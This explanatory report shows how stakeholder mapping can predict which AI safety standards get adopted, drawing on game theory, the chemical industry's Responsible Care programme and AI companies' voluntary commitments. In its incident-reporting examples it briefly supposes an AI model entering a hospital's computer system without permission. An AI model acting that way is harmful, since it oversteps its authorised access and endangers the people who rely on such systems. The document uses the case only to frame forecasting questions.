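# Mapping stakeholders to predict which AI safety standards get adopted

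## What a safety standard is and how one becomes normal practice

An AI safety standard is a written, shared rule on how to build, test, run or oversee an AI system so that it does less harm. Standards bodies, governments and companies have proposed many such rules, but few have become normal practice across the industry. Stakeholder mapping is a way to predict which ones will. An analyst lists the organisations whose choices can change the result, estimates what each wants and can do, and uses those estimates to predict the likely outcome.

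The Croatian standards body HZN defines a standard narrowly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) starts from a looser definition: a commonly agreed way of doing something. The looser definition fits AI better, because much of what AI companies follow never went through a recognised body. For example, CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running heavy computation on its chips, became an industry standard because almost everyone training advanced models used it. Mueller and Yoo also distinguish technical standards, which specify how a product connects or behaves or how to test it, from management standards, which specify how an organisation runs itself. ISO and IEC, the two large international standards bodies, have issued dozens of AI standards through a joint committee since 2017, mostly on management and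 terminology.

A standard sets out steps that one person can carry out and another can check, unlike a principle such as "AI should be transparent". *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 policy dialogue in which one participant described a sequence that runs from public debate to principles, then regulation, then standards that show how to carry out the regulation, and finally outside assurance. AI has not followed that order. Several developers began publishing their own safety frameworks in 2023, before a California law, SB 53, set transparency requirements for them.

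Four kinds of practice recur in the proposals. The descriptions below mostly follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risk.

- Risk management systems: an organisation's plan for finding its risks, coordinating the work of reducing them, and building in checks on its own decisions.
- Pre-release testing: trials of a model before the public can use it, including red-teaming, where testers play the attacker.
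- External audit: an outsider examines whether a developer does what its own rules, or the law, require.
- Incident reporting: developers and others record cases where an AI system caused harm, and share the record.

Some of these practices are more widely adopted than others. Developers commonly publish test results alongside a new model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of developers' frameworks as of February 2026. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) write in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that nobody has settled what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, or who should do it.

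### Compatibility standards and safety standards

A compatibility standard is a design rule that lets products work together. For example, once the intercom panel at the street door of a block of flats uses one type of signal, nobody has to persuade the owners to buy matching handsets, because any other handset is useless. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, give the thread on nuts and bolts as another example, and estimate that such rules make up about 43 percent of American National Standards; much of the rest concerns safety and performance measurement. The value of a compatibility standard to each user usually grows with the number of users, which economists call a network effect. More telephones on a network mean more people to call, and a popular file format attracts more software that can read it.

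People still fight over compatibility standards, and Farrell and Simcoe model the conflict as a two-player game. Each player earns B if it uses its favourite technology alone, and C if both use the same technology. A player whose favourite becomes the shared technology also earns a bonus D. As long as C is larger than B, the game has two stable outcomes, one for each technology, because neither player gains by leaving once both have matched. If D is small, the players can agree on a technology in a meeting. If D is large, each pushes hard for its own. In both cases they disagree about which standard to have, but both prefer having one to having none.

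Now suppose the owners consider smoke alarms linked across all six flats. Each alarm costs its owner 100 and, because fire spreads, gives every household in the building, including the owner's, protection worth 30. If all six owners fit one, each gets 180 worth of protection for 100 and comes out 80 ahead. If only five do, the sixth gets 150 worth without paying. An owner who fits one alone pays 100 for 30. Whatever the neighbours do, each owner is 70 better off not fitting an alarm, so six sensible owners may end up with none. In general, with n actors, a cost c to each adopter and a benefit b from each adoption to every actor, this trap exists whenever b < c < nb.

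This is a prisoners' dilemma with more than two players, in which free-riders take the benefit and leave the burden to others. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, base their theory of international standards on the difference between network effects, which produce a coordination problem, and spillovers like pollution, which produce a prisoners' dilemma. With compatibility standards, free-riding occurs mostly in the work of developing them. Once the standard exists, using it benefits the user.

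The owners gain less when the people at risk live elsewhere. If the alarms mainly protected the house next door, the six owners together might gain less than they spent, and even if they were perfectly united, they would have no selfish reason to act. Many AI safety rules are somewhat similar, since the victims of a serious misuse or accident need not be customers or shareholders of any developer.

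Mueller and Yoo, who favour voluntary standards, concede that a standard against algorithmic bias may cost an AI company money and return nothing soon. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a laboratory has the same problem if it alone lets hostile outsiders try to replicate its safety claims, because it falls behind rivals in a market where speed brings funding, staff and customers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough without incentives and accountability.

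Free-riding depends on what adopters gain and lose, though, and that can change, for example when a standard becomes cheaper or easier to adopt. *Building Trust* (2024) describes two security practices that became widespread without a general mandate: HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, and digital signatures on software. Free certificates helped HTTPS spread, and simple signing tools did the same for software signatures. The paper expresses doubt that AI safety standards will spread as easily, because making a model safer can mean limiting what it can do, and no free tool removes that tradeoff.

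The other way, which Mueller and Yoo rely on, is to make it riskier for firms not to adopt a standard. Firms that fear heavier regulation may accept a demanding voluntary standard to head it off, and a firm that follows a recognised standard has some evidence of reasonable care if someone sues it for negligence. The threat of regulation works only as long as firms believe it. Companies have a mixed record of keeping plain promises, according to a study of earlier voluntary AI commitments cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

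### Four routes to adoption

A safety standard can become normal practice through a vote in a formal body, a pact among firms, imposition by a dominant firm or network, or law. Farrell and Simcoe's list for compatibility standards is slightly different. It includes standards wars, in which rival designs compete for users until the market tips towards one, and converters, which join incompatible systems, as a travel adapter does. Neither is much use for safety standards, because tipping needs a network effect that most safety rules lack, and a converter can't replace testing a model.

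In a formal standards body, delegates negotiate a text and then vote on it. Most accredited bodies require a supermajority and a formal reply to every good-faith objection. The ISO/IEC (1994) procedures for the joint committee on information technology required approval by at least 75 percent of the national bodies that voted. Such rules tend to produce technically sound standards, but they also let dissenters cause delays. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares committees with open competition in a formal model. According to Farrell and Simcoe's summary, it finds that committees are more likely to reach agreement but take longer than the market does to pick a winner. Commercial stakes add to the delay, as they did at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core protocols, when the internet became a business. Standards bodies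 usually cannot enforce their standards, so a favourable vote mainly signals that members intend to adopt the standard.

A pact is quicker, because firms can choose whom to negotiate with. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers lost patience with the Task Force and set up their own consortium to standardise the web. AI has had several pacts. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists a promise of internal and external security testing before release. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information and fund research. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that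 six companies voluntarily agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month. Pacts are fully exposed to the free-rider problem, since a firm can stay out, or sign and do little.

Some actors are big enough to set a standard without negotiating it. AT&T long set the rules for connecting anything to the American telephone network. Walmart moved the market for radio identification tags by committing to one specification, and film studios did much to settle the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD. Farrell and Simcoe consider this route fast but risky, because it relies on the dominant party's judgement and motives. It has another advantage for safety standards, since a buyer or network that refuses to deal with non-adopters immediately removes the benefit of free-riding. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that standards set by corporate platforms will continue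 to dominate AI if the formal standards bodies cannot work faster.

Law can bind firms that would never have adopted a standard voluntarily. The US communications regulator coordinated the switch of American television from analogue to digital broadcasting, and the EU's AI Act and SB 53 now put duties on AI developers. But official backing alone does not guarantee use. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let police read encrypted messages. Few adopted it, a researcher found serious flaws, and the government dropped it within a few years. Law also relies on standards from the formal bodies. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests and then cites in the Official Journal.

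Most successful standards will probably become normal practice by more than one route. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that purely voluntary uptake is too weak and mandates are too slow. It predicts that rules will become more binding in stages, with publication venues and research funders acting first.

### The vocabulary, in one building

The smoke alarm example can also illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose the building's managing agent proposes that every flat must have a linked alarm and that an outside firm must inspect it each year.

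An actor is an organisation or group whose choice can change whether the standard becomes normal practice. Here the actors are the six owners, the managing agent, the freeholder who owns the structure, and the insurer. Having strong views does not make a neighbour across the road an actor. For AI standards, the list starts with the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

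Each actor's position is the outcome it prefers, on a scale from no standard to the strictest one proposed. For fire alarms in a block of flats, no rule could be 0, a cheap battery alarm in each flat 40, and linked alarms with yearly inspection 100. A family on the top floor wants 100, while the owner on the ground floor would settle for 40 because he can leave by the window.

Influence is how much an actor could move the outcome if it used everything it has. Attention, which the forecasting literature calls salience, is the share of that influence the actor will use on this issue. The insurer could double the premium, so we might score its influence at 80. But it covers thousands of buildings and gives this one only 5 percent attention, so its weight is 4. The top-floor family has an influence of only 20 but uses 90 percent of it, so its weight is 18. A fire in the next street could reverse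 that order within a day, because attention can change much faster than influence.

The status quo is what happens if nobody agrees on anything, which here means each owner does as they like. Actors compare a proposal with the status quo rather than with their ideal. If the ground-floor owner prefers whichever outcome is closer to 40, they will accept a motion at 70 over the status quo of 0 but reject one at 100. This gives power to the agenda setter, the actor who writes the proposal that others accept or reject. A managing agent who wants strict rules and knows the owners well will propose 70.

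A veto player is an actor who must agree before the status quo can change. If the lease forbids new wiring without the freeholder's consent, the freeholder is a veto player, however the owners vote. An owner who loses the vote and then never books the electrician is using an implementation veto, the power to defeat an agreed standard by not building or using it.

A coalition is a set of actors who not only back the same standard but also coordinate to get it adopted. The top-floor family, two other owners and the insurer form one when they agree on a motion and divide up the work of persuading the rest.

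The insurer can also announce that it will no longer pay for damage from a fire that starts in a flat without an alarm. This is a liability shift, a rule that moves a loss to whichever party has not adopted the standard. In the earlier calculation, leaving out the alarm saved an owner 70. Once the expected uninsured loss exceeds 70, even an owner who considers only their own costs has reason to fit one.

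### The order of work

The method has seven steps. Their order matters because a large coalition can do little if someone outside it can veto the standard, and no one can judge which coalitions will last before knowing who pays for the standard.

1. Define the outcome. "The owners pass the motion" and "an inspector finds six working alarms on 1 June" are different forecasts with different odds. For an AI standard the analyst chooses among four levels of adoption: announced, practised, verified by an outsider, or a norm that nearly everyone follows and would find costly to drop.
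2. List the actors, and estimate each one's position, influence and attention.
3. Find the blockers, both those whose consent the rules require and those who can quietly fail to carry the standard out.
4. Work out who pays for the standard and who gains from it, and whether any actor is able to shift the loss.
5. Predict which coalitions will form, and whether their members have reason to stay once the bills arrive.
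6. Compute a probability from these estimates, and see how far it moves when the doubtful ones change.
7. Check the forecast against events. That requires writing down the date and the test beforehand, so that on 1 June somebody can go round the building and press the buttons.

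## Deciding what will count as adoption

The method's first step is to define the outcome more precisely than "will AI companies adopt safety frameworks?" A safety framework is a company's published plan for measuring and limiting the severe risks of its models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twenty companies have promised to publish one and twelve have done so. In February 2026 there were still no standardised outside audits of these frameworks. So two forecasters who had made opposite predictions about adoption could both claim to have been right.

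A checkable question fixes five things:

- the practice, described so precisely that somebody could watch it happen
- the firms, by name
- the level of adoption
- the date
- the source that settles the answer, such as a register, a signed audit report or a company's own website on a given day

### Four levels and the evidence for each

| Level | What has to be true | Evidence that settles it | Evidence that falls short |
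|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The firm has publicly accepted the standard | A signed text, or a policy the firm has published | A report that talks are going well |
| Practised | The firm does what the standard asks | Dated records of the work, such as test results | The policy that promises the work |
| Verified | An outsider has checked and confirmed it | A signed finding by someone who had access and was free to report a failure | The firm's own summary of an audit |
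| Norm | Nearly all firms do it, and stopping is costly | Counts over several years, and a case where a firm stopped and paid for it | A high count in one year |

A recent example of the lowest level is the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories to ten principles for responsible development, about two months after negotiations began. A forecaster should record this only as an announcement, since that is all the companies have made so far.

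The December 2026 promise by six companies to hire outside auditors counts only as an announcement, though such promises are easy to rate too high. If the companies sign the contracts, hiring auditors will count as practised. The safety work itself can reach the verified level only through an auditor's finding. Payment card networks aim for that level with their data rules for large merchants.

Firms can also skip a level by practising a standard without announcing it. If a company guards its models well but never mentions it, outsiders can't tell it apart from a company that does nothing.

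### What chemical companies did after signing

The best evidence on the gap between the levels comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In October 1989 the main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The pollution code required them to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

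King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that American plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and industry, and scored it on the gap between its actual and predicted emissions, so a large plant in a dirty industry could still score well.

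Firms that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large and well-known firms. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. This second result is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. However, that test could draw only on firms that joined or left during the period. It is safer to conclude that membership did not help than that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly.

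Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over those years, but the speed-up after 1990 came from non-members. Members improved no faster than before, so the industry total alone would have made the programme look more successful than it was.

From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor, which moved the programme from "announced" towards "verified" in this report's terms. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compares members' plants with other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and finds no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities over the same years and finds no significant effect on how often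 accidents happened or how bad they were.

A likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a firm had a management system, and a firm can have an excellent system and still have high emissions. Verification confirms only what the standard requires, so a forecaster who cares about emissions has to ask about them directly.

Andrew King views the reforms more favorably. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry responded to the original study by adding outside verification and a way to discipline members, and that his later research suggests these steps helped. That research found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems that cut the generation of toxic chemicals. But the research appeared in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so the two later studies are better evidence on certification.

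Responsible Care may have done more to reduce accidents than pollution, even before it brought in auditors. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, list that work among the studies in which self-regulation improved performance. Asking whether Responsible Care worked is therefore too broad a question, since the answer may differ between emissions and accidents.

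### What AI companies did after signing

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

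The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had signed a year after the first group. The weakest commitment was the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone who steals them can use to run it. There the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

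These scores can be too low, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof, and some have good reasons to keep security details private. They can also be too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of the companies made no such models, and many of that half received the points because they had nothing to mark.

The wording of an indicator could greatly change the result. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. The answer to "Will AI companies share safety information?" could therefore be 100 percent or 12.5 percent.

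The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government first published on 21 May 2024, made a more precise promise. In the law firm Freshfields' summary, each company would publish a framework stating the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. Each would release the details before a summit in France in early 2025.

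Sixteen companies signed and four joined later. The December 2025 archived copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. If neither counts, twelve of the twenty (60 percent) kept the promise to publish, the same number that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out to assess in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If both count, fourteen did (70 percent). A forecast that at least two thirds would publish could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on how "framework" is defined.

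The twelve companies have actually published their frameworks. But the frameworks largely describe what the companies intend to do about risk, so they are still only announcements of risk management. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) found that implementation of such frameworks can be mixed.

Companies' safety frameworks had improved only partly by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that companies were publishing and updating frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and the EU, but that some frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. It graded nine companies' safety frameworks from B- to F, with five at D or lower.

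According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers gave the grades, largely from public material. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so a low grade may partly reflect a missing response. The index also cannot update the count of Seoul signatories, because it covers nine companies rather than twenty. The retreat that Axios describes is still relevant to the highest level of adoption, because a pledge that companies can drop with little consequence has not become a norm, however many of them signed it.

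### Why a signature is weak evidence

Suppose signing a pledge costs a firm s, doing the promised work costs c, and being seen as a member is worth r. A firm that signs gains r − s − c if it does the work and r − s if it doesn't. If outsiders can't tell whether a firm has done the work, a firm that cares only about its own gain will sign whenever r is larger than s and then skip the work.

Suppose an outsider catches shirkers with probability p, and each one caught loses F. A firm is better off doing the work only if pF is larger than c. Under the early Responsible Care programme, firms graded themselves and the association expelled nobody, so both p and F were close to zero.

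This also explains why poor performers might be especially keen to sign. Campaigners, regulators and courts are more likely to come after a dirty firm, so r is larger for it. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of smoke screen that makes firms look alike. It also gives them some protection if something goes wrong, because a firm can point to its membership as evidence that it was following accepted practice. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that the worst performers have the most to learn from the others.

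The reputational benefit seems to have been real. An accident at one chemical company tends to hurt the others, and Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its new institution. Members gained that protection in years when King and Lenox found no benefit in their emissions.

It is less clear that the worst AI developers are the quickest to sign. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven signatories of the White House commitments scored 69 percent on average, against 45 percent for the eight that followed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored much higher than the rest. But the study covered only companies that had signed, so it can't show whether firms with poor practice were more likely to sign. The AI evidence supports the simpler half of the argument, that many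 signatories do, or at least show, only part of what they promised.

### When weak pledges harden

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that a weak pledge can lead to a law. Safety frameworks are their best example. They began as voluntary documents, the Seoul commitments spread the practice, and SB 53 then made frameworks part of California law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that under SB 53 companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. A forecaster who dismissed the Seoul commitments as empty in 2024 would have missed this path to legislation.

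The order of events doesn't prove that the pledges caused the laws, and voluntary commitments can take many years to become binding, as they did in the chemical industry. In 1988, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87 percent of the industry's Responsible Care programme went beyond what regulation required. By 2002 only 25 percent did, because regulation had expanded to cover more of it. Certification became mandatory about sixteen years after the programme began.

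King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that, by one scholar's account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute's standards. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the earlier sum, the regulator raised both p and F.

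A signature should make a forecaster think later verification is more likely, but mostly where someone outside the industry can inspect and punish signatories, and where the forecast allows enough time. If a question closes six months after the signing, the forecaster will usually have seen only the announcement by then.

### One vague question, rewritten

"Will AI companies adopt incident reporting?" is nearly useless as a forecasting question because "adopt" is undefined. Someone could answer yes today because SB 53 covers incident reports, or no because Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

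A better version starts with definitions. Let the firms be Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Let a serious incident be one in which a company's model causes a death, does at least $1 million of damage, or enters a computer system without its owner's permission. Let the practice be publishing a dated account of each serious incident within 60 days. The vague question then becomes three:

1. **Announced.** On 30 June 2027, will at least three of the four companies have a policy on their websites that promises to do this? Copies of the websites saved that day settle it.
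2. **Practised.** Take every serious incident at the four companies between 1 July and 31 December 2027 that the company, a court or a government agency has confirmed by 31 March 2028. Will the company have published an account within 60 days in at least 80 percent of cases? The confirmations and the dated accounts settle it, and the question is void if there are fewer than five incidents.
3. **Verified.** By 31 December 2028, will an outside auditor or a government agency have published a signed finding, for at least two of the four, that it compared the company's internal records for those six months with its published accounts and found no serious incident missing? The company's own summary of the finding does not count.

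If a company hides an incident completely, nobody confirms it, so the practised question makes the company's record look better than it is. Only someone with access to the internal records can find the missing incident, and the verified question adds that check. The minimum of five incidents keeps a company with nothing to report from passing or failing by accident.

Answering a question about the norm level would require several years of answers to the verified question, and evidence that a company that stopped reporting lost a contract, paid a fine or suffered in some other way.

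Signs of a badly set question include:

- The verb is "adopt", "support" or "commit to", with no level attached.
- The firms are "the industry" or "leading labs", so that people can argue about membership afterwards.
- A firm can pass by having nothing to do, like the companies that earned points for marking images they never made.
- Nobody has said whether silence counts as failure.
- Partial compliance, such as Samsung's framework for devices, could fall on either side of the line.
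- The settling source may not exist by the closing date, or the firm in question can rewrite it.
- The standard's text may change before the date, and the question doesn't say which version applies.
- Two careful people would score the same evidence differently. Wang and colleagues' two scorers at first disagreed on nearly a quarter of their pairs, even with written criteria, so it is worth having two people try the question on last year's events before anyone forecasts next year's.

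## Listing the actors and scoring their interests and influence

The incident-reporting questions are about four companies, but other organisations can affect the answers. A state regulator could fine a company that hides an incident, and a large customer could switch to another supplier. The method's second step is to list the companies and these other organisations in an actor table, with a row for each actor and scores for its position, influence and attention.

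### Finding the actors

The best way to find actors is to follow the practice from first draft to routine use, asking at each point who must act, who pays and who can refuse. *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, an essay by a long-time participant in computing standards, describes five stages. Someone has an idea, backers choose or create an organisation to host it, members discuss it, they write it down, and firms implement it. The host is also an actor because it will expect something in return, such as new members or publishing revenue. The essay calls implementation the most difficult stage, and an analyst who lists only the drafting committee's members will miss most of the actors in it.

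Suppose a developer has promised to publish an account of every serious incident, and its model enters a hospital's computer system without permission. The hospital or the developer's monitoring staff must notice the intrusion. An engineer investigates, a lawyer decides whether it meets the definition of a serious incident, and an executive approves the published account. Later, an auditor may search the developer's records for unreported incidents, and an insurer may have to pay the hospital's claim. Several of these actors can quietly stop the report. The hospital may say nothing to protect its reputation, or the lawyer may read the definition narrowly. The developer pays for the staff time and bears most of the legal risk.

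Bryson (2004), in *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques*, suggests building the list in rounds. A small group writes a first version, a larger group adds to it, and then everyone considers who is missing from the group. Bryson cites Paul Nutt's study of 400 strategic decisions, which found that half failed, largely because decision makers neglected key stakeholders' interests or the information they held. This is a good reason to take the list seriously, though a neglected group is easier to spot after a decision has failed.

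Scholars disagree about how long the list should be. R. Edward Freeman's classic 1984 definition of a stakeholder includes anyone who can affect an organisation's objectives or is affected by them. Others count only those with the power to change the organisation's future. Bryson prefers a broad definition for public bodies, because democratic decisions should give weight to people without power. A forecaster has a narrower purpose, and can start with a broad list and then shorten it by imagining each actor making the opposite choice. If that would barely change the probability of adoption, the forecaster can remove the actor from the table, but should keep it on a second list in case it gains a powerful ally.

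### The power-interest grid

The power-interest grid is the simplest mapping tool and a good way to begin sorting the list. It is a square divided into four, with power on one axis and interest in the issue on the other. Bryson uses these names for the four groups:

- Players have high power and high interest.
- Context setters have high power but little direct interest.
- Subjects have high interest but little power.
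- The crowd has little of either.

To build a grid, a group writes each actor's name on a sticky label, places the labels on a wall chart and moves them around until everyone accepts the positions. The group can then draw arrows to show who influences whom, because an actor with little direct power may influence a powerful one. For example, an insurer that cannot order a developer to publish anything may be able to persuade a hospital to demand reports in its next contract.

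The grid was designed to help managers decide where to spend their effort. The University of Birmingham's *Power-Interest Grid*, a guide for people managing change in social care, advises them to engage closely with the players, keep the context setters satisfied, keep the subjects informed and only monitor the crowd. The guide also warns that this approach can neglect the people a change affects most.

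The grid also leaves out what each actor wants, so it can't produce a forecast, though it is useful for a first meeting. A regulator that wants every incident published and a developer that wants none published would both be classed as players, in the same corner of the chart.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

A second tool helps predict whose demands a company will listen to. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) sorts a firm's stakeholders by three attributes. Power is the ability to get the firm to do something it otherwise would not, through force, money or symbols such as prestige. Legitimacy is a general perception that an actor's behaviour is proper by its society's standards. A claim has urgency when it is very important to the stakeholder and the stakeholder finds delay unacceptable.

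These attributes combine into seven classes. The examples here apply them to a developer deciding whether to publish its incidents.

| Class | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A billionaire who could fund lawsuits but takes no interest |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | A university group that studies AI accidents |
| Demanding | Urgency | A lone protester with a strange theory about the company |
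| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | A regulator with no current case |
| Dangerous | Power, urgency | A hacker threatening to leak stolen incident records |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | A person harmed by a model who can't afford to sue |
| Definitive | All three | The same regulator after a death |

Mitchell and colleagues predict that managers will give low priority to stakeholders with one of three attributes (power, legitimacy and urgency), moderate priority to those with two, and high priority to those with all three. The priority depends on which attributes managers perceive, and their perceptions can be wrong. In 1993 the shareholders of IBM, General Motors, Kodak, Westinghouse and American Express had power and legitimacy, and the falling value of their shares gave them urgency. Top managers at those companies responded too little and lost their jobs.

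The scheme is most useful for spotting actors who lack only one attribute. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska, local residents had an urgent and legitimate claim but little power over Exxon. They gained power when the state government and the courts took up their cause. Someone harmed by an AI model could gain power the same way if a state attorney general took the case, so a forecaster should check which powerful actors might take up a weak actor's claim.

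The 1997 paper leaves its predictions for others to test. It counts how many of the three attributes an actor has, which treats the attributes as equally important and ignores differences in degree. A regulator that can only impose a small fine would get the same tick for power as one that can shut down a product.

"Salience" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Mitchell and colleagues use it for the priority that a firm's managers give to a stakeholder, while the forecasting literature uses it for the attention that a stakeholder gives to an issue. If campaigners give incident reporting 80 percent of their effort but a developer's managers hardly think about them, the campaigners have high salience in the forecasting sense but low salience to the managers.

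### Position, influence and attention

The forecaster's table gives each actor three scores from 0 to 100 for use in a calculation. The influence score corresponds roughly to power, and the attention score to interest or urgency. Legitimacy is not scored separately, but it can raise an actor's influence by getting the actor into meetings where others make decisions.

Position needs a scale with fixed points, or two analysts will mean different things by 60. For incident reporting, the points could be:

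- 0: no shared rule
- 25: developers tell one another about serious incidents in private
- 50: developers report serious incidents to a government in confidence
- 75: developers publish a dated account of each serious incident within 60 days
- 100: developers publish the accounts, and an outsider checks their internal records for missing incidents

An actor that would accept 50 as a compromise but would choose 75 if it could decide alone gets 75.

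An influence of 100 means the actor can move the outcome as much as the strongest actor can. As in the smoke alarm example, an actor's weight is its influence multiplied by its attention. A later step combines positions and weights into a probability.

How people describe the problem can change an actor's position. Bryson recommends plotting actors on a map, with power on one axis and support or opposition on the other, and redrawing it for each definition of the problem. A developer might support incident reporting as a way for companies to warn one another about attackers, but oppose it as a public record of its own mistakes. The analyst should therefore score each actor's position on the exact text in the forecasting question.

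### Working out what an actor wants

Organisations have reasons to misstate their preferences. A company can praise safety in general while working against the one clause that would cost it money. Evidence about its position is stronger when it comes from behaviour that would be hard to fake. Four sources are usually worth checking.

Committee votes are specific because they apply to a particular text on a particular day. But in international bodies the voters are often countries, so a national position may hide a company's own preference. A company can also vote for a standard it has no plans to use.

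Lobbying records can show that a company paid someone to discuss a bill, which is good evidence that the company cared about it. They are weaker evidence of the company's position, since a record may name the bill without stating which side the company took. Amendments the company proposed show its position, when an analyst can get them.

In consultation replies, organisations give reasons for their positions and often suggest exact wording. A request to change "publish" to "make available to the regulator" is better evidence of a company's position than ten pages of support for transparency. But a company may ask for weaker rules than it would accept because it expects to compromise. Organisations that never reply still have positions, so the replies alone don't provide a complete list of actors.

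A company's existing products and procedures are often the best guide to its interests. A developer that already has a system for publishing incidents can meet a publication rule with little extra work, and might like its rivals to have to build one too. A developer without such a system has a reason to ask for delay.

The history of Java, a programming language from Sun Microsystems, shows why behaviour matters when scoring an actor's interests. Sun submitted Java to two standards bodies in turn and, according to *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, withdrew both times. It left the first body after a misunderstanding about the procedures for maintaining the standard, and the second after Sun and that body failed to agree on intellectual property. Someone scoring Sun from its applications alone would have put it near 100 on a scale of support for an open standard, but the withdrawals suggest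 that it wanted one only on certain terms.

Joining a group is similarly weak evidence, since most of the White House signatories that belonged to an information-sharing forum earned no point for sharing information with the government. A member could hold any position from 25 upwards, and perhaps some below 25.

### Working out who has influence

Martin Weiss and Marvin Sirbu published a paper in 1990 on what makes a technology succeed in standards committees. According to the summary in *Why Standardization Efforts Fail*, two of the main factors were firms' willingness to make written technical contributions and sponsors' understanding of the market. Participants who only attended meetings or offered ideas usually did much less well.

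An analyst can estimate influence by counting each company's written contributions. If one company drafted eight of the ten working papers behind a standard and another sent a delegate who never wrote anything, the first probably had more influence on the text. It is less clear that the drafting caused the influence, because a large company can more easily spare engineers to write drafts, and firms may write more when they already expect to win. Market power and patents can also give a company influence over a committee.

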